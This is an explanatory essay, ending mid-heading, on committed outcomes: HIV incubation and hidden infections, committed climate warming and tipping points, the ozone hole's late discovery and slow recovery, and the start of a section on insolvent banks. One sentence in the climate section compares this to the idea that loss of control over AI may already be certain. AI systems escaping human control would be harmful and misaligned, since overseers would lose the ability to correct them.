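Suppose first that everyone develops AIDS exactly 11 years after infection. The people who have AIDS today are then those who already had the virus 11 years ago. Infections have doubled 12.8 times since, so the number of infections per case is

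2^(11/0.86) ≈ 7,100

If half of people instead fall ill after 6 years and the other half after 16, the average is still 11 years, but the ratio falls to about 250. Almost all the visible cases are people with the shorter incubation period, since hardly anyone had the virus 16 years ago. In general, the visible share of infections is the average of 2^(−t/T), where t is a person's incubation period and T is the doubling time. As with early COVID-19 deaths, this share depends mostly on how many people fall ill unusually early.

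Two findings from San Francisco allow a rough estimate of how many people had HIV for each AIDS case. Among 31 men who already had HIV when they joined the hepatitis studies, two had developed AIDS after an average of 61 months. Hessol and colleagues estimated that 39 per cent of infected men would develop it within 9.2 years. A gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, roughly matches both findings if the time from infection to AIDS has a mean of 11 years and a standard deviation of 4.5 years. This curve implies that there were about 230 infections for each case, and that people who fell ill during the growth phase had caught the virus only 4.4 years earlier on average.

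The figure of 230 is rough, partly because it relies on just two men out of 31. A wider curve, on which a tenth of people fall ill within five years, gives about 125. Varying the American growth rate across its interval gives a range of about 110 to 480.

If one person brought HIV to the United States in 1971, the same curve puts the first AIDS case around 1978, whereas a fixed delay of 11 years would put it in 1982. Within CDC's group of linked patients, the earliest known symptom was a skin lesion in Los Angeles in February 1978. A man in New York, whom investigators could not link to the group, dated his Kaposi's sarcoma to January 1975. This is only a loose check, because the arrival date is uncertain by about two years either way. Still, variation in the incubation period probably brought the first cases about four years earlier than the average would suggest. Statisticians later ran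 this kind of calculation in reverse to estimate past infections from AIDS diagnoses.

The disease also looked milder than it was because its incubation period varied widely from person to person. In 1985 the CDC noted that two-thirds of men who had carried the virus for more than five years had no related illness, and called this "an encouraging indication" that infection did not always lead to rapid illness and death. Many of these men developed AIDS later.

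### Slow growth and a longer delay

HIV infections in the United States took about 100 times as long to double as COVID-19 infections did in Britain in March 2020, but the average time from HIV infection to AIDS was about 170 times as long as the time from coronavirus infection to death. After allowing for individual variation, HIV infections doubled nearly eight times before the resulting AIDS cases appeared, compared with about six times for COVID-19 infections before the resulting deaths.

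Slower growth made delays in responding less harmful. COVID-19 infections could grow fivefold in a week, while HIV infections grew by less than 2 per cent. The US Public Health Service issued its first advice on preventing transmission in 1983, 21 months after the first report of AIDS. That was quick for a disease whose cause nobody had identified, but at the growth rate early in the American epidemic, infections would have quadrupled in the meantime.

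### What people could still prevent after 1981

In 1981, no treatment could cure HIV or slow the disease, so the future illnesses of people already infected were committed and would occur even if transmission stopped at once. In the group of men that Hessol and colleagues studied, new infections peaked between 1980 and 1982 and fell sharply in 1983. Yet AIDS cases among the group's 6,875 men kept rising. CDC notes in the Global Health Chronicles archive record 55 cases at the end of June 1983 and 76 in early November. By August 1985 there were 262.

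Changes in behaviour probably explain part of the fall in new infections. Among men in Manhattan, rates of rectal and throat gonorrhoea fell by 59 per cent between 1980 and 1983. However, the men at highest risk also tended to catch HIV first, which left fewer people for the virus to infect. By then, individual precautions offered less protection, because a new partner was much more likely to have the virus. CDC retested 60 of the San Francisco men who had been free of HIV in 1984, and nine had caught it within an average of 14 months, five of them despite having reduced their number of partners.

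Elsewhere, many more infections could still be prevented when AIDS was recognised in 1981. By 1996, donor rules and blood screening had almost eliminated transmission through blood products in the United States, and safer behaviour had greatly reduced sexual transmission between men. Even so, 343,000 Americans had died of AIDS by that year. Worldwide, HIV had infected nearly 75 million people by 2014, the great majority of them after 1981 (Faria et al., 2014). Among people who already had the virus in 1981, some whose disease progressed slowly lived long enough to benefit from the antiviral drugs that researchers developed after isolating it.

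## How much warming is already committed?

Carbon dioxide warms the planet for as long as it stays in the air, but the oceans delay part of the effect. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, warned that the delay could be several decades. A later academy report, *Changing Climate*, estimated only 15 years. It therefore treated the modest warming so far as nearly the full effect and underestimated how sensitive the climate is, according to *Global warming in the pipeline* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The first AIDS investigators made a similar mistake when they assumed an incubation period of less than a year.

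By 2025 human activity had warmed the planet by 1.38 °C and was adding about 0.27 °C a decade, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*. How much more warming is committed depends on what people do next. People use "warming in the pipeline" under several different assumptions, which has caused confusion.

| Assumption | Emissions it requires | Further warming |
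|---|---|---|
| Concentrations of greenhouse gases and aerosols stay constant | Emissions continue at the rate needed to replace what nature removes | Large, but spread over centuries |
| Carbon dioxide emissions stop | Net zero carbon dioxide | Near zero after 50 years, and probably within 0.3 °C either way |
| All emissions stop | No carbon dioxide, methane, aerosols or other pollutants | A temporary rise, then slow cooling |

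### Constant concentrations or zero emissions?

People could still emit about half as much carbon dioxide as today and, at first, keep its concentration in the air constant, because land and oceans absorb about half of what people emit. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) traces a widespread misunderstanding to the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The report emphasized the warming expected at constant concentrations, and many readers thought this warming would result from past emissions. Most of it would come from the future emissions needed to keep concentrations constant.

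That future is still possible. *Committed Global Warming Risks Triggering Multiple Climate Tipping Points* (Abrams, Huntingford and colleagues, 2023) considers what would happen if some industries couldn't eliminate their emissions and large-scale removal of carbon dioxide proved unworkable. Small continuing emissions might then hold concentrations roughly constant.

The zero-emissions commitment is measured from net zero, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air then falls, but some of it stays there for a thousand years or more, much longer than the main CFCs that damage the ozone layer.

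Stopping all emissions would instead warm the planet at first. Burning coal and oil also produces sulphate aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight. They wash out of the air within weeks, so their cooling effect would soon disappear, while methane would take a decade or more to decay. The planet would then cool gradually as methane and other short-lived gases declined. The warming from greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide is currently about as large as the cooling from aerosols (Palazzo Corner, Siegert and colleagues, 2023, *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization*), so the long-run result depends mainly on carbon dioxide. But the temporary rise could take the planet past a temperature limit, especially if aerosols are hiding a lot of warming.

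Existing power stations and vehicles will also keep emitting unless their owners retire them early. MacDougall and colleagues treat this as a separate delay, in the economy rather than the climate.

### Why warming roughly stops when emissions do

While emissions continue, the ocean's surface warms faster than the deep water. Heat flows downwards, which keeps the surface cooler than it would eventually become. Once emissions end, the deep water keeps warming and the temperature difference narrows, so less heat flows down and the surface warms.

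At the same time, land and oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, so the amount in the air falls. This weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the surface. After a few decades, the two effects are similar in size.

Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, derive an approximate formula for the warming part, which applies from about 50 to 200 years after emissions stop:

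T × (1/r − 1) × t/τ

T is the warming when emissions stop, and t is the number of years since. r is the share of the eventual warming at current concentrations that has already happened. The deep ocean takes roughly τ years to catch up.

For example, suppose the planet has warmed by 1.5 °C and r is 0.6. Holding concentrations constant would eventually add another 1.0 °C. If τ is 250 years, about a fifth of that, or 0.2 °C, arrives in the first 50 years. If emissions stop instead, falling carbon dioxide needs to provide only 0.2 °C of cooling over those 50 years to cancel it. Warming can therefore almost stop for decades after emissions end, even when the commitment at constant concentrations is large.

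Sanderson and colleagues estimate that, on average across ten climate models, the ocean effect adds 0.216 °C after 50 years and the loss of carbon dioxide subtracts 0.231 °C. After 100 years the figures are 0.338 °C and 0.360 °C. Ocean mixing carries both heat and carbon downwards, which may partly explain why the averages are so close. But models with a large warming effect don't reliably have a large cooling effect, so the net effect after 50 years ranges from 0.19 °C of cooling to 0.33 °C of warming across the ten models.

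Emissions affect temperature fairly quickly. In simulations shown in Skeptical Science's *Stop emissions, stop warming*, the warming from a single release of carbon dioxide peaks after about ten years, at 0.0022 °C per billion tonnes of carbon. On that basis, one year of emissions at the 2025 rate adds about 0.025 °C.

### How certain is the levelling off?

The largest comparison, the Zero Emissions Commitment Model Intercomparison Project (ZECMIP), used 18 models. In its main experiment, MacDougall and colleagues increased carbon dioxide in the air by 1 per cent a year until total emissions reached 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, enough for about 2 °C of warming. They then cut emissions to zero. Fifty years later, the simulated temperature had fallen by an average of 0.07 °C across the models, with results ranging from 0.36 °C of cooling to 0.29 °C of warming.

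In all the models that Sanderson and colleagues could analyse in detail, the cooling from ocean carbon uptake was too small to offset the warming from the drop in ocean heat uptake. Whether a model warmed or cooled therefore depended heavily on plants and soils. Many models leave out thawing permafrost, which releases carbon, or the shortages of soil nutrients that limit plant growth. Even so, the team found that ocean warming causes more of the disagreement between models than carbon does.

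ZECMIP's design may exaggerate how much temperatures change after emissions stop. Its simulations raise atmospheric carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year, which requires ever-larger emissions, well above today's by the end. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, instead kept emissions at 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century before stopping them. The temperature change 50 years later was about 30 per cent smaller on average than in ZECMIP, whether it was warming or cooling.

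For about 2 °C of warming, the IPCC estimated a more than two in three chance that the 50-year change is under 0.3 °C. According to a summary published with Palazzo Corner and colleagues' review, there is about a one in six chance that further warming exceeds 15 per cent of the total, and this estimate may need to be raised.

An error of 0.1 °C matters for a 1.5 °C limit. On the IPCC's best estimate, 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon cause 1.65 °C of warming, so 0.1 °C corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Climate Change Tracker estimates that about 130 billion tonnes can still be emitted for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. A zero-emissions commitment of +0.1 °C would therefore use up more than the whole remaining budget. Over longer periods, continued emissions matter far more, since another 50 years at the present rate would add about 1.35 °C.

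Temperatures may also fail to level off if emissions stop at higher levels of warming. *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares simulations in which emissions stop at several levels of warming. In the preliminary results, temperatures stay close to level when emissions stop at up to 2 °C of warming. At higher levels, the models differ more, and most show continued warming.

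*Zero Emissions Commitment depends on warming level* finds the same pattern in a version of the UK Earth System Model. Above 2 °C, the temperature rises by a further 0.2 to 0.6 °C over about 150 years. The size of the effect may not be typical, because an earlier comparison found unusually strong warming in this family of models. But the explanation applies more widely, because land eventually absorbs less carbon and each tonne removed from the air has less effect when concentrations are high. Under the standard formula for carbon dioxide's warming effect, a fall from 900 to 850 parts per million produces about half as much cooling as a fall from 450 to 400.

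Even if the surface temperature stabilised, the deep ocean would keep warming and ice sheets would keep melting. Palazzo Corner and colleagues put the rise in sea level at about 0.6 metres per degree of warming after 100 years, 4 metres after 2,000 years and 7 metres after 10,000 years. At 1.5 °C of warming, that is about 0.9, 6 and 10.5 metres.

### What does Hansen's 10 °C mean?

James Hansen and colleagues estimated that today's greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by 10 °C, or 8 °C if present aerosol cooling continued. Both figures are for equilibrium, when the oceans, ice sheets and other slow parts of the climate have fully adjusted to a constant human influence. That would take many centuries or millennia.

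Much of the figure comes from slow changes that ordinary estimates of climate sensitivity leave out. Ice sheets shrink and leave darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, and natural releases of greenhouse gases add to the warming. Hansen and colleagues estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 4.8 °C if the ice sheets stayed the same, or about 1.2 °C for each watt per square metre of extra heating. Greenhouse gases from human activity provide about 4.1 watts per square metre, which would cause roughly 5 °C of warming, and the slow changes account for the rest. With the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C per doubling, the same calculation gives about 3 °C before the slow changes.

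When the draft appeared, some readers thought it said that the world was committed to 10 °C of warming. Hansen (2023), in *Equilibrium Warming = Committed Warming?*, replied that the draft didn't use the word "committed". The published abstract says that equilibrium warming is not committed warming, and that a rapid phase-out of emissions would prevent most equilibrium warming. Hansen and ZECMIP agree on this point.

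The climate scientists James Hansen and Michael Mann disagree about how sensitive the climate is and how much warming aerosols have concealed. Hansen, Kharecha and Sato (2023), in *“A Miracle Will Occur” Is Not Sensible Climate Policy*, argue that cutting emissions and removing plausible amounts of carbon dioxide can no longer keep warming below 2 °C. Mann considers another Hansen paper, *Global Warming in the Pipeline*, far outside the mainstream and thinks it doesn't meet the standard of evidence needed to overturn accepted findings. His first objection is to the word "pipeline" in the title.

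Hansen and his colleagues predicted that cleaner air would raise the rate of warming to at least 0.27 °C a decade after 2010, and human-caused warming from 2016 to 2025 matched that rate. But this does not establish Hansen's estimate of climate sensitivity, since a strong aerosol effect and a moderately sensitive climate could produce similar warming. Scientists lack the direct long-term measurements of the aerosol effect needed to tell these explanations apart. A study at ETH Zurich adds some support for higher warming. It gives more weight to models that match recent temperatures and the planet's energy imbalance, and projects 25 per cent more warming for the same emissions, according to bne IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more*.

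Higher sensitivity would affect the zero-emissions commitment much less than the equilibrium figure. In Sanderson and colleagues' 2026 analysis, a 10 per cent reduction in r raises the commitment at constant concentrations by about 0.5 °C but the 50-year zero-emissions commitment by only 0.05 °C. Still, the two models in which warming outweighed cooling had high sensitivity, so if Hansen is right, temperatures are more likely to keep rising after emissions stop.

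### Crossing a threshold before the change shows

Some parts of the climate system may have tipping points, thresholds past which a change sustains itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer. Beyond a certain temperature, the ice sheet would keep shrinking even if the climate warmed no further.

The table gives central estimates, with ranges in brackets, from *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, a 2022 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues.

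| System | Threshold for global warming | Time for the change to unfold |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C (1.0 to 2.0) | About 10 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1.0 to 3.0) | 2,000 years (500 to 13,000) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8 to 3.0) | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C (1.4 to 8.0) | 50 years (15 to 300) |

Present warming is already within the threshold ranges for reefs and both ice sheets. Crossing the threshold for Greenland might not look dramatic. The ice sheet holds enough water to raise sea level by about 7 metres. If it melted evenly over 10,000 years, sea level would rise by 0.7 millimetres a year, a fifth of the present rise from all causes. The loss would probably not be steady, but observers could not tell from its speed in any one decade whether the ice sheet would eventually stabilise.

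The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks. If the flow weakens, less salt reaches the north and the water sinks less readily, which weakens the flow further. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections* (Drijfhout et al., 2025) examines climate simulations that continue past 2100. In the runs where the circulation shut down, deep winter mixing in the northern seas collapsed around the middle of the 21st century, decades before the shutdown was complete.

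The IPCC considers a shutdown within about a century unlikely even with very high emissions. But Hansen and colleagues consider it likely if greenhouse gases keep growing rapidly, because they think most models respond too weakly to fresh water from melting ice.

Coral reefs react much faster. Unusually hot water makes corals expel the algae that feed them, and the corals may die if the heat persists or returns before they recover. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by the University of Exeter, lowered the central estimate of the reef threshold to 1.2 °C of warming, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C, and concluded that reefs were already crossing it. Present warming is above the central estimate but within the range.

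### Can early-warning signals help?

As a system approaches a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers look for this slowing by measuring the size of the fluctuations and the correlation between one year's value and the next. If disturbances fade over about k years, the correlation is e^(−1/k).

If the recovery time doubles from 5 to 10 years, the correlation rises from 0.82 to 0.90. If researchers compare two 50-year periods, the standard error of the difference is about 0.10, which is larger than the change they want to detect. They would need roughly 275 years of data from each period for the change to reach two standard errors. More frequent measurements would not help much, because detection depends mainly on how many recoveries the record covers.

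The method is more promising for systems that recover within months, because a few decades of data include many recoveries. For ice sheets and ocean currents, the records of direct observations are short compared with the processes involved. Changes in measurement methods can also produce a false warning. Early sea temperatures came from scattered ships and recent ones from satellites and buoys, so the recorded fluctuations may change in size even if the real ones don't.

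Two analyses of the Atlantic circulation show how uncertain predictions of its collapse can be. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, by Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023), used sea surface temperatures since 1870 to predict a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent interval from 2025 to 2095. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, by Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024), tested this kind of prediction with different temperature records and assumptions, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. A loss of stability may still be a reason for concern, but it can't give a reliable date for a collapse.

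### When an overshoot is reversible

*Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie et al., 2021) uses simple models to show that a slow system can cross a tipping threshold and still return to its original state if temperatures fall again soon enough.

Many systems close to a tipping point behave roughly like this equation:

dx/dt = (x² + p)/τ

Here x describes the state of the system, τ is its response time, and p measures how far conditions are past the threshold. When p is negative, the system has a stable state to settle in. When p is positive, that state disappears and x starts to grow, slowly at first. Suppose that p follows a smooth arch (a parabola), rising to a peak P and then falling, and stays above zero for D years. The system recovers only if

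P × (D/τ)² < 4

Quadrupling the peak halves the time available. With P at 0.25 in the equation's units, a system can overshoot for up to four times its response time without tipping. That is 40 years for a system that responds in 10 years, and 4,000 years for one that responds in 1,000. A 100-year overshoot would therefore tip only the faster system. These response times are illustrative, but the contrast helps explain why an overshoot may damage reefs without tipping an ice sheet. The ice sheet would still lose ice during the overshoot, and chance fluctuations could tip a system that the formula classifies as safe.

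Ending emissions would not by itself end an overshoot. If the zero-emissions commitment is near zero, the temperature stays close to its peak, perhaps for centuries. Lowering it by 0.3 °C would require removing about 670 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 16 years of emissions at the present rate, if removal cooled the planet as effectively as emissions warm it. Some caution is warranted because the simple climate models tested in Sanderson and colleagues' 2025 experiments tend to predict a larger fall in temperature after removal than full climate models do.

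Whether an outcome is already committed therefore depends on which intervention is assumed, and the same would apply to a claim that loss of control over AI is already certain. If Greenland's threshold is 1.2 °C, the ice sheet might be committed to melting even if carbon dioxide emissions stopped today, but not if people also removed enough carbon dioxide to bring the temperature back below 1.2 °C in time. Removal counts as an available intervention only if someone can carry it out on that scale.

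## Why was the ozone hole found late, and why has it lasted so long?

The ozone layer, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Since about 1980, a large share of the ozone over Antarctica has disappeared every southern spring. The cause is chlorine and bromine from industrial gases, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. Like carbon dioxide, CFCs build up in the air and do harm for decades, but countries have almost completely stopped making them.

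### Eleven years from warning to discovery

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they survive until they drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in another reaction, and can then break down more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland thought CFCs might stay in the air for 40 to 150 years and reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 concentration. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

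The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. Halley's October average was about 300 units until the early 1970s but had fallen to about 200 by 1984. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported the fall in *Nature* in May 1985 and suggested that CFCs were responsible.

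A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had already reported unusually low ozone at Syowa station, but he presented the finding at a conference and few people noticed. His measurements covered about a year, while Halley's record was long enough to show a decline.

### What happened to the satellite data?

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since late 1978. Bhartia and McPeters both worked on its data. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), they reject as misinformation the popular story that the satellite's software threw away the low readings as errors and that NASA discovered the hole in its own data only after the British paper appeared.

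The software did reject many of the readings. It calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, covering totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them. But the team noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

Other delays were much longer. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre at Wallops Island, reported around 200 units at Halley and asked whether satellite data could confirm this. Wallops worked with balloons and rockets, and no record shows that it passed his question to the satellite team in Maryland. That team could not have answered anyway, because its processing was nearly nine months behind. It reached the October 1983 data in June 1984 according to Bhartia and McPeters, or in August according to the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt in a RealClimate post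 (2017).

The team first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its intended life of one year, but soon ruled that out. It then compared the satellite's readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which were about 300 units, roughly twice as high. The South Pole readings were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake, and the scientists responsible later retracted them. Halley's readings were correct, but the British had not sent them to the international archive that NASA used.

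New South Pole data from October 1984 agreed with the satellite measurements. The team submitted a summary to a conference in December and presented the first map of the hole, which covered the whole continent, in August 1985. By Bhartia and McPeters' dates, 22 months passed between the satellite measurements and the map. Processing took eight of those months, waiting for reliable ground data took four, and the other ten passed before the conference.

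Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and RealClimate relies partly on their statements. But they date the conference summary five months before the British paper, which contradicts the popular story. The software's limits caused some confusion, and a single faulty comparison made a correct measurement look wrong for months.

### Why theory missed the hole

Before 1985, scientists expected CFCs to destroy ozone mainly about 40 kilometres up, where there is little of it. Models predicted that the world would lose only about 1 per cent of its total ozone per decade. Natural variation and drifting instruments would have hidden a change that small for ten years or more.

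Forecasts had also become less alarming while the hole was growing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual global ozone loss of 16.5 per cent. It lowered the forecast to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

The models left out chemical reactions on the surface of cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in compounds that do not destroy ozone. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over Antarctica, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn those compounds into chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms, which destroy ozone at the heights where ozone is most plentiful. The loss ends when the air warms and the vortex breaks up.

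The main reaction cycle in this cold air requires two chlorine monoxide molecules to combine, so doubling their concentration makes the cycle run about four times as fast. This helps explain why a gradual rise in chlorine led to a steep loss of ozone. A model calibrated on the rest of the world would have given little warning, because ozone at lower latitudes had barely changed.

### How long does the chlorine take to clear?

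If emissions stop and natural processes remove a constant share of a gas each year, the amount left after t years is

S × e^(−t/τ)

Here S is the amount at the start and τ is the gas's average lifetime in the air. The time it takes to fall to a threshold S* is therefore

τ × ln(S/S*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a lifetime of 100 years and a stock 1.5 times the threshold, the wait is about 41 years. CFC-12, once the standard gas in refrigerators, has a lifetime of about 100 years. CFC-11, a common foaming agent, has a lifetime of about 52 years, which would cut the wait to 21 years.

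The formula can also be used to estimate how much acting late delays recovery. In the 1980s the main CFCs were building up by roughly 4 per cent a year. With a 100-year lifetime, an extra 4 per cent takes almost four years to clear. Stopping emissions a year later would therefore have pushed recovery back by nearly five years, including the year of delay.

A partial cut in CFC emissions can leave the amount in the air growing. In the mid-1980s the air held roughly 20 years' worth of CFC-12 emissions. Natural processes removed about 1 per cent of that amount a year, equal to a fifth of annual emissions, so emissions had to fall by about 80 per cent just to keep the concentration from rising.

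### The Montreal Protocol

The first version of the Montreal Protocol, which countries adopted on 16 September 1987, required much less than that. Governments tightened it within five years.

| Agreement | Limit on CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut by half by 1999 |
| London, 1990 | End production by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End production by 1996 |

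Developing countries had until 2010 to switch, with money from a shared fund to help them. Industry moved first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026.

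CFC emissions continued after production ended because old building insulation and landfills still leak the chemicals. Air also takes several years to travel from the ground to the Antarctic stratosphere, where ozone-depleting substances peaked only around 2000.

### An illicit source of CFC-11

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, so its concentration should have kept falling steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They concluded that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, and that someone was probably making the gas in secret.

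Air samples can reveal a hidden source of a gas by showing that the gas is declining more slowly than it should. Around 2012 the atmosphere held roughly 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11. Because CFC-11 has a lifetime of 52 years, that amount should have fallen by about 104,000 tonnes a year without any emissions. The measured fall was only about 48,000 tonnes, so emissions were adding about 56,000 tonnes a year. Leaks from old products could account for those emissions at the time. The decline then slowed further, and although changes in the movement of air explained part of the slowdown, leaks could not explain the rest.

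Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers using the gas. By 2019, after the Chinese authorities cracked down, global emissions had returned to about their 2008–2012 level.

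Discovering the new source took more than five years, but emissions fell about a year later. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year for six years comes to 78,000 tonnes, about 1.5 per cent of the CFC-11 in the air. That delays the gas's return to any given level by about nine months, according to the decay formula. The true delay will be longer, because some of the illicit CFC-11 is still inside foam and will leak out later.

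Rigby's team could locate the source because it happened to be upwind of two good stations. Many other regions have no such stations. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed an unexplained gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that the treaty controls.

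### When will the ozone layer recover?

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page links to the next edition's executive summary and gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report.

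By 2025, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere had fallen about a third of the way from their peak to their level before the hole, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). That took 25 years, so at the same pace the rest would take another 50, until about 2075. Projections put the hole's recovery earlier, around the late 2060s, as leaks from old products taper off, though The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts it in the 2070s.

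Permitted uses may also slow recovery. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators expected only about 0.5 per cent to escape and thought production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* that found this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. The study estimates that these emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), from about 2066 to about 2073. Even the earlier date is much later than WMO's estimate of 2040, possibly because the study measures recovery differently, so the length of the delay is more informative than the date.

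Recovery is hard to see from one year to the next. The hole's average area during the peak season was 18.7 million square kilometres in 2025, the fifth smallest since 1992, and 25 million in 2026, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the increase to an unusually strong polar vortex. The fall in ozone-depleting substances since 2000 has made the hole an estimated 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres smaller than it would otherwise have been, which is less than the 6.3 million it grew in that one year. Someone who looked only at those two years might conclude that the treaty was failing.

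### Why late discovery did not make the loss permanent

The chlorine lasts for decades, but ozone recovers quickly. Sunlight constantly makes more of it, and the Antarctic hole closes every year when the vortex breaks up. Ozone returns as the chlorine declines because the loss does not sustain itself the way the melting of an ice sheet can.

Governments could also act on the cause before anyone had seen its worst effect. They were already negotiating over CFCs because of Molina and Rowland's theory, and they signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the Halley paper. Bhartia and McPeters say the hole arguably did not directly influence the signing of the Montreal Protocol, though it greatly helped persuade politicians and the public to accept the phase-out. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and they could sell substitutes.

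Continued growth in the production of ozone-depleting substances would have done far more damage. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production grew by 3 per cent a year. By 2065, that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. Even with the treaty, the extra ultraviolet light has caused skin cancers that the ozone layer's recovery cannot undo.

Some of the success was luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He argued that if industry had based its refrigerants and sprays on bromine, a year-round, global ozone hole could have formed by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

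## How can banks stay insolvent for years without failing?

A savings bank can become insolvent even if every borrower pays on time. It takes deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice and lends the money for up to 30 years at a fixed rate. If interest rates rise, the bank soon has to pay its depositors more, while its existing borrowers keep paying the old rate.

### A worked balance sheet

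Suppose a bank has lent $100 million in mortgages at 8 per cent, which borrowers will repay in equal annual instalments over 30 years. It owes depositors $95 million, on which it pays 6 per cent. Interest rates then rise by four percentage points. New mortgages now earn 12 per cent, so nobody would pay full price for loans that earn 8. The borrowers' instalments come to about $8.9 million a year. Discounted at 12 per cent, the 30 instalments are worth only $72 million. The bank still values the loans at $100 million in its accounts, because the borrowers owe that much and are paying on time.

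| $ million | Before the rise | Just after | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans in the accounts | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Loans at market value | 100 | 72 | 71 |
| Deposits | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Capital in the accounts | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Capital at market value | 5 | −23 | −26 |

The bank is insolvent by $23 million as soon as rates rise. The loss appears in its accounts gradually, as it pays 10 per cent on deposits that fund loans earning 8 per cent. Ignoring running costs, reported capital takes three years to fall to almost nothing. Many real borrowers repay early, which makes the loss smaller. If these borrowers repaid over 12 years, the loans would be worth $82 million just after the rise, and the bank would be insolvent by $13 million.

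Depositors who might lose money have good reason to withdraw it from an insolvent bank, as large depositors at Silicon Valley Bank did in 2023. Deposit insurance removes that reason by guaranteeing full repayment up to a limit. Insured depositors can then ignore the bank's condition, and the bank can cover its losses by attracting new deposits. The authorities have to decide to close it, and the insurer then needs enough money to repay the depositors.

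### How much of the American industry was insolvent?

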